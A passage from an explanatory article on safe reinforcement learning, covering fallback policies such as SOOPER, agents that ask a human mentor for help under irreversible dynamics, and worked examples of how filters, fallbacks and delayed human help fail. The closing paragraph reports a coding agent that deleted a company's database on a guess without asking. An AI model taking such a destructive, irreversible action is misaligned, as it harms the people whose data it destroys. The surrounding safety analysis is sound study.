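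Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five simulated tasks. On tasks where a rival method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. It also stayed within the budget on a pole-balancing task where the agent saw only small grey images, and on a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from two million steps of old data.

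SOOPER was then tested on a real race car, in a task much like SBSRL's, with a fallback policy from a simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and it met the safety constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work on hardware despite delays in the controls and measurements. But the published results are averages over five random seeds, which could hide an occasional bad collision.

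### Asking a person for help

The agent can also ask a person in situations that it does not recognise. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can work if mistakes are irreversible and nobody can reset the agent. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The score $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes it, as in real life, where people see only whether an accident happened. The aim is to make this difference small:

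$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{agent}).$$

Multiplying the scores is much stricter than averaging them, because a small risk at every step makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long run.

The agent needs a way to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that following the mentor's advice for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. If $L = 0.1$ and the situations are 0.05 apart, the extra risk is at most 0.5 percentage points. The agent does not need to know $L$. García and Fernández similarly used distance to decide when to return to the baseline.

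The first result is that, even with this assumption, any agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, the agent learns too little from old answers about new situations.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn. Even the family "brake if the wall is closer than some distance" is not simple enough if an adversary chooses the situations, because the adversary can always pick a distance between those where the agent knows to brake and those where it knows not to. The family becomes learnable if the distances vary randomly and do not concentrate too heavily in a narrow range. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which, under such conditions, both the extra chance of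 catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help go to zero as $T$ grows.

A useful robot has to do its job as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to ordinary rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows their own path, so an agent that falls into a pit is compared with a mentor who did not fall. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, counts the trapped agent as a success.

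Their algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks a mentor for help when the state is unlike those it has asked about before. They prove that any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Roughly, this is because the agent cannot tell which mistakes would be catastrophic, so it has to act almost exactly as the mentor would. Earlier results of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one.

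The theorem guarantees that the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. Both $\sqrt{T}$ and $T/\ln T$ meet this condition, but they imply very different workloads for the mentor. Over a million steps, the mentor would receive about 1,000 requests at the first rate and about 72,000 at the second.

Learning may also be extremely slow. When $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on total lost reward grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the bound on the average loss per step shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, cutting the bound on the average to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if $n = 1$. With $n = 12$, one number for each of the walking robot's joint angles, it takes $10^{26}$ times as many. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may be much easier. The bound also compares the agent only with its mentor, so the agent inherits the risk of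 any unsafe advice.

### How each kind of intervention breaks down

A filter fails when its model is wrong. Suppose a filter's model uses a friction coefficient of 0.7 for the road. The filter lets a car drive towards a wall at 10 m/s until the wall is 7.3 m away, and then brakes fully. If the coefficient is really 0.2, the car hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s. An ensemble helps only if at least one network predicts the danger. The delivery robot whose data contain no accidents would pass every check and still have the accident. Tracking its total cost would not help either, because the total stays at zero until the accident and then jumps to 200.

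A fallback policy that is safe from the initial state can still fail from the state where it takes over, even if that state is viable, meaning that some other policy could avoid failure from there. Suppose a car's fallback policy always brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it takes over 15 m from a wall on a dry road, the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it with more than 7 m to spare. SOOPER's rule accounts for this by estimating the future cost of the fallback policy, but the estimate has to be right in states that policy may never have visited.

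A trusted policy can also become unsafe when conditions change. In a simulated parking task, García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the car's controls. The copied policy, which had never crashed before, then kept hitting the wall, even though the agent added no exploration noise and the baseline behaviour took over in unknown states.

Human help can come too late. Plaut and colleagues' theory assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. But if a driver needs 1.5 seconds to take over a car moving at 10 m/s, the car travels 15 m in that time. If it requests help 15 m from the wall, it reaches the wall just as the driver takes over. To stop in time, it would have to request help more than 22 m away on a dry road and more than 40 m away on a slippery one. Since it can't detect in advance which kind of road it is on, it always has to use the longer distance.

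Software agents can often wait much longer. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have paused for an hour to ask whether the volume was safe to delete. But an agent asks only if it recognises that it does not know, and this one later reported that it had guessed.
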